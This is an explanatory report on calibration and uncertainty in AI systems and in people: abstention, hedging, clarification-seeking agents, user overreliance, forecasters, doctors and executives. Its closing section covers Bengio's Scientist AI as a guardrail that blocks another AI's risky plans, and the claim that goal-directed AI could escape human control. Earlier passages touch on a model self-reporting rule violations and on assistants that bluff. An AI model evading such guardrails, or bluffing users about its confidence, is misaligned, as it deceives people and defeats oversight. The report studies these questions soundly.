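The 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers that users would see. At an AUROC of 0.71, the system would answer 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and decline the other 59%, so about one in eight of the answers it gave would be wrong. To reduce that to one in twenty, it would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers, according to the formulas that Yona and colleagues used to generate the confidence figures. The 97% depends on the exact shape of the simulated data, so it is only a rough guide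 to real systems.

Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is relative to the benefit of a right answer. Per 100 questions, the system that answers everything gets 75 right and 25 wrong, and the cautious one gets 36 right and 5 wrong. If a right answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, the scores are 50 and 31, so answering everything is better. If an error subtracts five points, the scores are −50 and 11, so caution is better. The two policies score the same when an error subtracts about two points.

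Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC figures for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies. The best current models may do better than these older ones, but Yona and colleagues found the same trade-off when they plotted more recent models' results on a revised version of SimpleQA. Most models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the more accurate ones declined many questions and gave fewer right answers in total.

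Yona and colleagues suspect that models are fundamentally limited in recognizing what they don't know, and that they have improved mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at this. Other researchers believe that models' internal activations distinguish true statements from false ones, and that better probes will find the difference. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for every obscure fact, because probes that detect falsehoods on one kind of question often fail on another. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained to report its own misbehavior learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules, but not hallucinations. This would be expected if the model had no internal sign that its hallucinations were wrong, though it doesn't prove that no such sign exists.

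### Hedging

A model can give a doubtful answer and flag it as doubtful instead of withholding it. Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, so about 60 are right. If it abstains, users lose those right answers. If it states all 100 as facts, users also get about 40 false ones with no warning. If it hedges, users get the right answers and know to check all 100. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence, and treating a properly hedged error as a wrong guess.

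For this to work, the hedges have to vary with the model's confidence. A model that adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer tells users nothing about which ones to check. Yona and colleagues call their aim *faithful uncertainty* and measure it in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question repeatedly. Its internal confidence in an answer is the share of replies that don't contradict it. If four out of ten replies contradict "1961", the confidence is 0.6.
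2. Estimate how sure the wording sounds, as the probability that a reader would give to the answer from the wording alone. (In practice another language model makes this estimate.) "He was born in 1961" might come to 0.95.
3. Take the gap between the two, here 0.35, average it over all the claims in the response and subtract the result from 1.

In a version of the score adjusted for how often a model is sure, 0.5 means that the model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

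Yona and colleagues think that developers can improve this score more easily than they can eliminate errors, because the model only has to report its own state accurately, whether or not that state matches the world. For the same reason, the method gives no warning of errors that the model repeats every time, which is its main weakness. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can correct them. A model can also be faithful but badly calibrated. If it gives the same answer nine times out of ten but such answers are right only half the time, its faithful report of 90% confidence will be 40 points too high.

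Hedging therefore doesn't make a model any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but unlike abstention, it leaves the decision to someone who knows the stakes. A request for a date usually doesn't reveal whether the user needs it for a quiz or a legal document, so the model has no basis for choosing a confidence threshold. A user who learns that the date has about a 60% chance of being right can use it for the quiz and look it up for the document.

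A model can also give a less precise answer. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it could say "sometime in autumn" if it was sure of the season but not the date. Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioral calibration* for giving the most useful response that meets a confidence threshold t. An auditor can test for it by checking how accuracy and error rates change across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability. Kalai and colleagues add that explicit probabilities can sound absurd, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

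Training a model to hedge well is difficult because the correct hedge depends on which questions the model can answer correctly, and that changes during training. Once the model has learned a fact, an example that trains it to say "I don't know" teaches it to hedge unnecessarily. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its own confidence.

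A commercial objection to hedging is that users prefer decisive answers and may mistake hedges for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a response can express doubt about only one date or line of code and read normally otherwise. That would probably annoy people less than a general disclaimer, but developers would still have an incentive to make their models sound more certain than a competitor's.

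### Asking, searching and referring

An agent that has to act can't always pass its doubts to a reader, but it can often do something to reduce them. It can ask the user what they meant, look something up or hand the case to a person. Each of these costs time or money. If a step costs c and raises the chance of success from p to p′, it is better than acting at once when:

(G + L) × (p′ − p) > c

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy a shirt but doesn't say whether it should be black or white. With no clue to the color, the agent has a 50% chance of being right, so if G and L are both 1, acting at once has an expected value of 0. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 and raises the chance to 90%, asking has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose instead that the customer described the shirt fully, but the agent struggles to find it among the shop's many similar ones.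 Its chance of being right may again be 50%, but the customer has nothing to add, so asking would only incur the 0.1 penalty.

A single confidence score can't show whether an agent is unsure about the request or about its next action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate the two separately at each step. An agent had to ask for clarification if its uncertainty about the request reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

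Matsnev tested this on simulated household tasks and shopping tasks, after removing essential details from half of them. One household instruction, for example, became "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instruction and continued. He ran five language models on 100 tasks for each method and scored their requests by F1, which combines two shares: how many of the agent's requests were necessary, and how many of the incomplete tasks led to a request. An F1 of 1 is perfect. The table gives the averages over the five models, with a simple comparison in the last row:

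| | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence figure | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One figure, which the agent can look back on | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Two figures | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking about every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that asked about every task would get an F1 of about 0.67, since half of its requests would be necessary and it would miss no incomplete tasks. The new method barely beat that score on the household tasks and fell short of it on the shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 did well in the household simulation, where 94% of its requests were necessary and it asked about 48% of the incomplete tasks. On the shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete ones.

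The extra reporting may also make agents worse at their main job. The average success rate across the study's five benchmarks was 28.6% when agents reported one figure and 27.0% when they reported two. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, though GPT-5.1's success on one set of website tasks fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do. The agents remained overconfident about their actions under every method. Matsnev expects training to work better than prompting, and cites a small model whose accuracy in asking for clarification rose from 36.5% to 65.2% after reinforcement learning.

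A model with a search engine must also decide when a search is worthwhile. Yona and colleagues argue that access to search makes it more important for a model to recognize what it doesn't know. An agent that can't gauge its own uncertainty will search for facts it could already supply, or skip a search that it needs. It also can't judge what to believe when a web page contradicts it. They cite several studies in which search agents used their tools far too often. Kalai and colleagues note that search doesn't help a model count the letters in a word, and that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

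Handing a case to a person changes the threshold itself. The formula at the start of this section assumed that holding back is worth 0. If it is worth A on average, the agent should act only when:

p > (L + A) / (G + L)

Suppose G and L are again 1, a specialist would get 90% of such cases right, and each referral lowers the payoff by 0.1. Then A is 0.7 and the threshold rises from 50% to 85%. An agent that is 80% sure should refer the case, although it would be right to act if no specialist were available. In an emergency, doing nothing does harm, so A is negative. If A is −0.5, the threshold falls to 25%.

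MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes modules that developers could add to existing medical diagnostic systems, designed by an international group that includes the physician Leo Anthony Celi. One module calculates an "Epistemic Virtue Score" to check whether the system's confidence fits the evidence and the complexity of the case. If the confidence is too high, the system flags the mismatch and requests particular tests or more of the patient's history, or recommends a specialist. A related paper, *Beyond overconfidence*, makes deferring to others and seeking information explicit design aims.

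The proposal responds to earlier studies in which intensive-care doctors deferred to AI systems they thought reliable, even against their own intuition. Lange, one of the designers, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that disagreeing with a fluent system takes a lot of effort on a busy shift. He thinks the system should have to show its uncertainty, so that clinicians don't have to second-guess a tool that sounds sure. In March 2026 the group was still building the framework into working systems and introducing it to clinicians in a Boston-area hospital network, so there was no evidence yet that it prevents errors. The framework also depends on the self-check being accurate, and a system that is wrong about its diagnosis may also be wrong about the strength of its evidence.

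### What reaches the user

A model's uncertainty helps only if the user notices it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence, measured from token probabilities, with people's confidence in the same answers. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, but not the token probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

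| AUROC | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models could distinguish doubtful answers fairly well, but their explanations conveyed little of that doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

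Steyvers and colleagues also had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose and fell with these phrases. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But this didn't improve readers' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The readers weren't experts and had no other source to consult, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. The warning would have been more useful if they could have abstained, looked the answer up or asked someone.

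People may also stop abstaining once an AI offers them an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that it almost always got wrong, so that relying on it couldn't be a sensible shortcut.

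In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. When nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they would have got right without the AI's advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without stakes was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

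Three of the experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering gained them money on average only if their chance of being right was above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, the paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 74 out of 100, got 17% right and declined to answer 2%. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for participants without AI.

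Money did make people more careful. They consulted the AI less often and got more answers right when they had access to it. When the researchers reminded them of the stakes before each question, the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, but people without AI declined 41%. The last experiment displayed the AI's advice automatically, as search engines often do, and the results were similar.

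These experiments measured the effect of bad advice, and people might have good reason to hold back less often when an AI is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and other leading models often answered most of the same film questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one. The experiments also didn't test whether people would have held back more if the AI's answers had expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that they might have, since just a few words of doubt lowered readers' confidence.

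## Whether calibrated people make fewer costly mistakes

People who know how far to trust their own forecasts ought to make better decisions. There is good evidence that some people are well calibrated and that a short course can improve forecasts. The evidence that calibrated people make better decisions is weaker, because most studies compare people who already differ in confidence and probably differ in other ways too.

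### Weather forecasters and political experts

The US National Weather Service began issuing probability forecasts of rain nationwide in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programs and experiments that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

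The temperature result is more surprising, since most people give ranges that are far too narrow. Murphy and Winkler, in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, describe an experiment in which forecasters gave a range of temperatures and said how confident they were that the true temperature would fall inside it. The task is much the same as giving a 90% range for the length of the Nile, except that forecasters do it as part of their job.

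Feedback is the usual explanation for their skill. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained, and will then make another forecast. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, note that earlier studies also found good calibration in expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who repeatedly get clear results.

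But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Professional golfers see the result of every putt and still overestimate how many they sink. One reason may be that, unlike forecasters, they don't write down a probability before each putt, so they have no record to compare with the results. Weather forecasters also start with long records of past weather, and they weren't randomly assigned to the job, so these studies can't isolate the effect of feedback.

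Political experts work under much worse conditions. In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins describes a project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that ran for almost 20 years, because Tetlock had to wait to see how the forecasts turned out. He gave experts three possible outcomes for a political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They rated how likely each outcome was on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

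In his 2005 book, Tetlock reported that the experts were overconfident on average and that simple rules for extending past trends were more accurate than they were. An expert on elections may wait years for a result and can then argue that the forecast was nearly right. Tetlock measured overconfidence directly, but he didn't test whether faster results would have corrected it.

### Teaching people to forecast

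Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services. The team ran experiments within the tournament. Mellers and colleagues report on the tournament's first two years, from 2011 to 2013, when volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

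In the first year, the team randomly assigned volunteers to get no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability. The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. The team also randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in groups.

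The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so on a yes-or-no question their scores are twice what the method in this report's first section would give. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.50 on such a question.

| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
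| Alone, first year | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| In a team, first year | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Alone, second year | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In a team, second year | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The course improved these scores by 8% to 13%, and working in a team helped more. The training looks better in a question's middle weeks, because in the second year its effect was unclear in the first and last weeks. Across all days, though, trained forecasters did better in both years.

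The training improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, with stronger statistical evidence for the improvement in resolution. The course therefore did more than teach people to move their probability estimates toward 50%.

The Good Judgment team ran the experiment for two more years and revised the course, which never took more than about an hour. Among people who forecast alone, probability training improved scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four years. These figures leave out people who answered few questions, so the groups were no longer exactly the ones the team had drawn at random. Forecasters could see their own Brier scores, but having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference to scores.

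In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which lessons they had used. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past ones were more accurate, but using the course's political science lessons was not linked to better accuracy. This result is only suggestive, because forecasters may have used comparisons on the questions where good ones were easy to find.

Even the trained forecasters remained somewhat overconfident, especially when they claimed to be certain. When the tournament's forecasters gave an event a probability of 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues blame this on people not updating their forecasts, since many made one and never returned to it.

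After the first year, the researchers took the top 2% of forecasters, called them *superforecasters*, and put them in teams of 12. These forecasters revised often, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. They scored 0.19 in the middle weeks. Their success shows that forecasting skill lasts from one year to the next, because a lucky group would have fallen back toward the average. It doesn't show that anyone could learn to match them, because the researchers selected them for their results and gave them talented teammates.

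Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) tested feedback more directly in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. They recruited 125 Dutch interns, each of whom diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, a second learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third also got the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All the interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without help. The table converts their average confidence from a scale of 0 to 10 into percentages.

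| | No feedback | Right or wrong | Diagnosis explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Overconfidence | 8 points | −1 point | −4 points |

Feedback eliminated the interns' overconfidence on average, but mainly by making them better at reading X-rays. Their confidence rose, though by less than their accuracy. Confidence also became a somewhat better guide to which interns were accurate, accounting for 5% of the differences in accuracy among interns without feedback and 19% among those who got explanations.

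Staal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the interns became better judges of themselves or just better at diagnosis. On difficult X-rays, where doctors most need to know their limits, feedback didn't bring the interns' confidence any closer to their accuracy, but the test included only two such X-rays.

### What a better forecast is worth

The tournament's forecasters didn't have to act on their predictions, and the organizers paid them the same however accurate they were. We can still estimate the value of their improvement, because the Brier score is closely connected to decisions.

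Suppose an action gains 1 − t dollars if an event happens and loses t dollars if it doesn't, so the confidence threshold for acting is t. A forecaster gives the event a probability q and acts if q is above t. If the event happens, she misses a gain of 1 − t whenever t is above q, which averages (1 − q)² / 2 over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the event doesn't happen, she loses t whenever t is below q, which averages q² / 2.

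In both cases, her average loss compared with perfect foresight is half her Brier score as the first section defined it, or a quarter of the score that Mellers and colleagues use. Training that lowers the latter score from 0.40 to 0.36 therefore saves about one cent per dollar at stake on each decision, and going from 0.36 to the superforecasters' 0.19 saves about four cents. Someone making a single decision would hardly notice these savings, but they would matter a great deal to an insurer or an intelligence agency that makes thousands of decisions.

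The calculation assumes that thresholds are evenly spread and that people make the best choices given their forecasts. Studies of real decisions are needed to show whether people act on their forecasts sensibly.

### Finance chiefs and investors

In the largest such study, *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. They asked for a forecast of the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also asked for a low figure, which the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure, which it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The two figures make an 80% range.

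Over 13,300 forecasts, the ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. A range containing the middle 80% of past yearly returns would have been 42.2 points wide, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a wider one.

The 36% is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. The decade also included the 2008 financial crisis, but even in the calmest quarters the ranges contained only 59% of returns, and the comparison with past returns doesn't depend on what happened in that decade. Executives did widen their ranges in turbulent times, but not by enough.

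Experience didn't seem to fix the problem. Benefits Canada, a trade publication, reports that a later study of 14,800 such forecasts over 12 years found the executives' best guesses were accurate on average. But the executives underestimated how widely returns vary, which is overprecision, the error that ruined Zillow's home-buying business. Some stayed overconfident even after their forecasts had proved wrong.

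Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were too sure about the stock market were also too sure about their own companies' projects. Their companies also invested slightly more. An executive whose long-run forecasts were one standard deviation more overprecise (too sure), a typical gap, worked at a company that invested an extra 0.6% of its assets each year, compared with an average of 8.7%. A similar gap in one-year forecasts went with slightly more debt.

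This study measured overconfidence properly and separated it from optimism, but it can't establish that overconfidence caused the investment. Ben-David and colleagues looked for evidence of causation in what happened when a new finance chief arrived. Investment rose by 0.7 points more under a more overprecise chief, but the result was statistically weak, and a board that already planned to expand might have chosen a bold candidate. The results were also inconsistent. Overprecision about the long run clearly predicted investment but not debt, while overprecision about the next year clearly predicted debt but not investment.

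Investing more is a mistake only if the projects don't pay off, and borrowing more is a mistake only if the company can't repay. To show that overconfidence was costly, researchers would need to compare the returns on the extra projects with what the money could have earned elsewhere.

Private investors' losses are easier to count. In *Boys will be Boys*, Barber and Odean (2001) examined the accounts of more than 35,000 households at a discount stockbroker between 1991 and 1997. In theory, investors who are too sure of their information trade too often and lose money. Men traded 45% more than women. Trading lowered men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72, so the men's extra trading cost them about $930 a year on a $100,000 portfolio.

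However, Barber and Odean didn't measure any investor's confidence. They used sex as a stand-in, relying on psychological research showing that men are more overconfident than women about subjects such as finance. Men might also trade more because they enjoy it or have more time for it. According to the UC Davis press release *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, 62.5% of the men and 47.8% of the women in a third of the accounts said they had good or extensive investment experience. That difference could come from overconfidence, but some of the men may really have had more experience.

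The study is good evidence that frequent trading is expensive for both women and men, but much weaker evidence that a better-calibrated man would have traded less.

### Doctors who don't ask for help

Research on doctors comes closer to the decision that matters most for an uncertain AI, which is whether to go ahead or get help. *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the malpractice insurer CRICO, discusses a 2013 study in which Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors got information in stages, as they would with a real patient. Before the last stage, they could name anything else they needed, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference books.

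The doctors diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and 6% of the harder ones. But their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, they were 58 percentage points overconfident on the harder cases.

More confident doctors asked for fewer tests. Doctors asked for more reference material on the harder cases, but CRICO reports that they generally didn't seek more tests or consultations. If their confidence had fallen as far as their accuracy, most would presumably have wanted a second opinion.

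The researchers chose how difficult the cases were and measured the doctors' confidence and accuracy. They didn't change anyone's confidence while holding the case fixed, so another trait could explain why confident doctors asked for fewer tests. Nobody knows whether the tests these doctors skipped would have led to the right diagnosis.

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the cause. It reports three online experiments with British family doctors. In one, 194 doctors read short descriptions of two patients, gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty. They then saw further findings that fitted the first diagnosis but could also fit other diagnoses. For one patient, the doctors first saw a list of about 20 possible diagnoses, which the researchers hoped would make them less certain.

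Doctors changed their first diagnosis about half the time. For each extra point of certainty on the ten-point scale, the odds of changing it were about 20% lower. Across the experiments, doctors who were surer of their first idea also looked for less information and judged new findings with more bias.

The list of diagnoses did not clearly make doctors less certain, so it provided no causal evidence. Certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and doctors changed their diagnosis almost as often without it (47%) as with it (50%). Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that a list can even backfire when doctors find their own diagnosis on it and take that as confirmation. The link between certainty and stubbornness is only a correlation, and some of the sure doctors may have had good reason to be sure.

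*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared doctors who had to consider how far to trust an AI's list of diagnoses with doctors who didn't. The two groups' diagnoses were equally accurate. But the doctors in the first group overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, so the exercise had not calibrated them, and the study can't show whether calibrated trust would have made their diagnoses more accurate.

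### When overconfidence pays

Overconfidence may have benefits, since evolution and competition should have made it rare if it only led to mistakes. In one evolutionary model of competition for resources, populations tend to become overconfident when the resources are valuable compared with what individuals lose by competing for them.

An overconfident person can make better decisions than a calibrated one. Suppose two people want a prize worth 4, a fight reduces each one's payoff by 1, and the stronger one wins. Each claims the prize only if she thinks she is the stronger. Someone who knows she has a 40% chance of being stronger will stay out, which is a mistake because a fight would gain her 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 0.6 on average. If she overestimates her chance at 60%, she will claim the prize and gain that 0.6 on average, or more if her rival sometimes backs down.

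If the prize is worth only 1.25, the same overconfidence makes her lose 0.5 on average, so the benefit depends on the stakes. It also depends on her using a poor decision rule. Overconfidence helps in this example because it happens to correct a threshold for fighting that was too high. If she compared the prize with the cost, she would see that a prize of 4 is worth fighting for at any chance above 25%, and she would not need to overestimate her chances.

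Confidence can also make success more likely in ways that better decision rules don't replace. It can make a bluff convincing, or keep someone working at a hard task long enough to succeed. An overconfident salesperson who expects to close 70% of her deals may close 55%, and still earn more than a calibrated colleague who expects to close 50% and does.

But successful people are a misleading sample. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor (2008) that overconfident managers take big risks and so end up either at the top or out of a job, while other managers stay in the middle ranks. If so, a survey of finance chiefs will find many overconfident people even if overconfidence harmed most of those who had it.

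### Good forecasters in a changing world

Forecasters with a strong record in ordinary times may still misjudge unusual events. One question in the tournament asked whether there would be a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which was how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods. They lowered the figure as the deadline approached, but on December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

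On this question, trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gave the event a 15% chance throughout would score 1.44 if it happened, and someone who gave it 19% would score 1.31. The trained teams scored worse because they were a little surer that nothing would happen. They may still have been right to be surer, since an event with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

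Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI benchmarks, though the experts came closer.

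This may be because forecasters start from how often similar things have happened, as the Good Judgment course teaches. That usually works well, but it depends on the future resembling the past. A technology that improves faster than earlier ones has no good comparison, so a careful forecaster will tend to underestimate how fast it improves.

Averaging many forecasts doesn't fix an error they all share. If 30 people make independent errors of about 10 points, their average will typically be off by less than 2 points. But if all 30 share an assumption that makes their forecasts 10 points too low, the average will also be 10 points too low, and their agreement will make it look trustworthy.

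Other forecasts of AI turned out better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of predicted scores on several AI benchmarks. The middle forecast for FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. The larger errors were again underestimates. But these forecasts covered only about a year, so there was less time for events to diverge from them.

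The superforecasters' misses on AI shouldn't be counted as separate failures, because if AI improves faster than expected, many forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Their good record on other subjects still counts in their favor on those subjects. It was weak evidence that they would forecast AI well, because they had earned it mostly on questions about politics and economics, not on how fast a new technology would advance.

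### What carries over to AI

An AI in training can get the same kind of feedback as weather forecasters, and far more of it. Developers can give it thousands of questions with known answers and score its confidence on each one, which is how small models learned to be calibrated on familiar questions. Tetlock's experts had to wait years for as many results. Once a model is in use, though, it may never get feedback on its answers, much like a doctor who never hears from a patient again.

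People and models also seem to have similar limits. Doctors' confidence hardly fell on cases they nearly always got wrong, and language models given computer tasks gave similar estimates whether they usually succeeded or usually failed. Superforecasters did poorly on a subject where the past was a bad guide, and models trained to report their confidence did worse on unfamiliar questions. These failures may have different causes, so what helps people may not help a model. For example, the interns improved after seeing 20 X-rays, but nothing suggests that a model would learn as much from 20 examples.

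AI systems are already close to the best human forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that top human forecasters were still slightly ahead in July 2026 and that AI would catch up in about six months. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who thinks closing the remaining gap will be very hard for AI, because it requires excellent calibration and "knowing when not to be confident". Good Judgment grew out of the tournament and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in people staying ahead.

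The arguments for useful overconfidence apply poorly to most of what AI systems do. An author's confidence doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests, and an assistant that bluffs deceives the person it is supposed to help. Persistence is an exception, because an agent that gives up whenever its chances look poor will miss some tasks it could have finished. But its developer can deal with that by lowering the threshold for continuing, without giving the agent a false belief about its chances.

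Researchers cannot make a finance chief less sure of her forecasts, hold everything else constant and see what her company earns. With an AI model, they can collect one set of answers, apply different confidence thresholds to them and count the mistakes. In the penalty experiment described earlier, researchers withheld answers with low stated confidence and scores rose, though only the decision rule had changed. This is better causal evidence than any of the studies of executives, investors or doctors provide, but it comes from test questions rather than decisions with real consequences.

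Shared errors are likely to be a bigger problem for AI than for people. Superforecasters read different newspapers and argue with one another, yet they still misjudged AI in the same way. If a company uses a thousand copies of one model, all of them have the same training and the same blind spots. When the model gives wrong answers with high confidence on one kind of case, every copy will act on them, and checking with another copy will seldom reveal the mistake.

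## Caution in very capable AI systems

People usually become better calibrated by making mistakes and seeing the results, but that can't help with a mistake too large to undo. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio includes "confidently wrong predictions about the harm that some actions could yield" among the things people must avoid with a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human.

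Bengio thinks ordinary training makes overconfident predictions likely. Several theories often explain the same data equally well, and nothing in the training pushes a neural network to keep track of more than one. More data of the same kind may not show which theory is right, since records can show that two things occur together without showing which causes the other. A network could therefore be confident that an action is safe only because it arbitrarily settled on one theory, when an equally good theory predicts that the action would be deadly.

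### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine estimates how likely something is by averaging the theories' predictions, with more weight on the more probable theories.

A theory's probability depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so a theory that is ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability. The longer theory can still become as probable if it explains the data much better.

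Scientist AI would also have no goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals to escape human control. Their system would be intelligent but would only report probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a *guardrail*, a separate system that checks another AI's plans and blocks the risky ones. The design doesn't rule out misuse, because someone could build an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

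In 2025 this was still a research plan. Researchers had tried the necessary training methods only on narrow problems, with short theories and networks much smaller than the leading models. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's answers to approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows, because its training has a single best solution. But those probabilities would be correct only given the data and the starting probabilities, either of which may be misleading.

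### A bound on the risk of harm

Averaging can hide a danger. Suppose theory A has a probability of 95% and puts the chance that an action causes serious harm at 0.1%. Theory B has the other 5% and puts it at 50%. The average is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 2.6%

A guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action, even though it has a 50% chance of causing harm if B is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a more cautious rule, which uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. That estimate is 50% here, so the guardrail would block the action. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which, so the committee can't underestimate the danger if it follows its most worried member.

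To decide which theories are still plausible, the rule ranks them from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The top theory always stays. For B the combined probability is 100%, so B stays if α is 0.05 or less. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more theories.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/P, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is never below the true chance of harm. Here P is the probability the system gave the true theory before it saw any data. If A and B started at 50% each and α is 0.04, the bound is 1 − 0.04/0.5, or 92%. It covers every action the system ever considers, so the risk of failure doesn't build up from one decision to the next.

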